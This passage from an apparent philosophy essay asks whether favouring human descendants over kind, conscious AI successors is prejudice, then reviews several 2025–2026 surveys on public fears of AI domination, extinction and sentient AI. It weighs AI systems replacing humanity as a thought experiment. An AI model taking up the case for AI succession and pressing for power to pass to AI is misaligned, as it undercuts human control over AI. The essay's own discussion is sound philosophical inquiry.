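Almost everyone would prefer the kind AIs to the tyrants. Someone who treats descent as necessary can agree, and say that humanity would continue under the tyrants but that nobody should want it to continue that way. It is much harder to argue that we should favour the tyrants because they are ours.

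A defender of the descent test might reply that tyrannies end. The tyrants' great-grandchildren might free the prisoners and be ashamed of their families, while a world without humans may never get them back. This is a good reason to hesitate, but it depends on what the descendants might become. If we knew that the caste would be just as cruel in a million years, its human ancestry would do little to recommend it.

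In real life, nobody will tell us for certain that AI successors are kind and conscious. People can refuse to hand over power to today's AI systems for all the reasons in the table other than ancestry. Harm, lack of consent and bad values would also count against a dangerous group of humans, and doubt about consciousness would count against any successor that might feel nothing, whatever its origin. So rejecting AI successors needn't be a prejudice, even if ancestry turns out not to matter.

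Comparing the two worlds can't show whether ancestry matters at all, because they differ in so many other ways. A test would need human descendants who are as kind and happy as the AIs. Panickssery would presumably still choose the descendants. She could do so without thinking less of the AIs, just as a couple can conceive a child without thinking less of adopted children. It would be more like prejudice if the AIs already existed and she ignored their suffering because they had no human parents.

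### What surveys have asked

Samuel thinks the average person would probably find the symposium's ideas repugnant. That seems likely, but recent surveys mostly measure people's fears about AI rather than whether they would accept it as a successor.

Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* (2025) reports a July and August 2025 survey that asked 1,509 American adults how concerned they were about several issues, including "AI dominating humans". About 21 per cent were extremely concerned about this, 20 per cent very concerned, 28 per cent somewhat concerned and 25 per cent not concerned at all. The headline figure of 69 per cent therefore includes many people who were only somewhat concerned. "Dominating" also suggests force, so someone could be very concerned about it and still accept a peaceful successor.

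The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes a survey of 2,000 American adults conducted that autumn. About 64 per cent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 per cent wanted development as quickly as possible. Of the reasons against advanced AI that participants rated, extinction, human enfeeblement and concentrated power received the most support. The institute works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and it gave participants a short description of key terms first, which may have affected some answers. The results also don't show what people would think of AI that was proven safe.

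In a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in May and June 2026, 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent put AI among their two most important issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that a quarter of all voters expected extinction but did not rank AI as a top issue. "Don't care" is too strong, because a voter may care about extinction but think that no politician can do anything about it, or be more worried about next month's rent.

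An older series of American surveys comes closer to asking about AI as a kind of being. In *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) asked about banning sentient AI and giving it rights. But people could support rights for a sentient machine without wanting it as humanity's successor, or want to ban such machines because the machines might suffer.

A survey could test the role of ancestry by describing the same peaceful, happy and conscious future population to all participants, but telling half that it descends from humans and half that humans built it. Any difference between the two groups' answers would show how much ancestry matters to people, but not whether it should matter.
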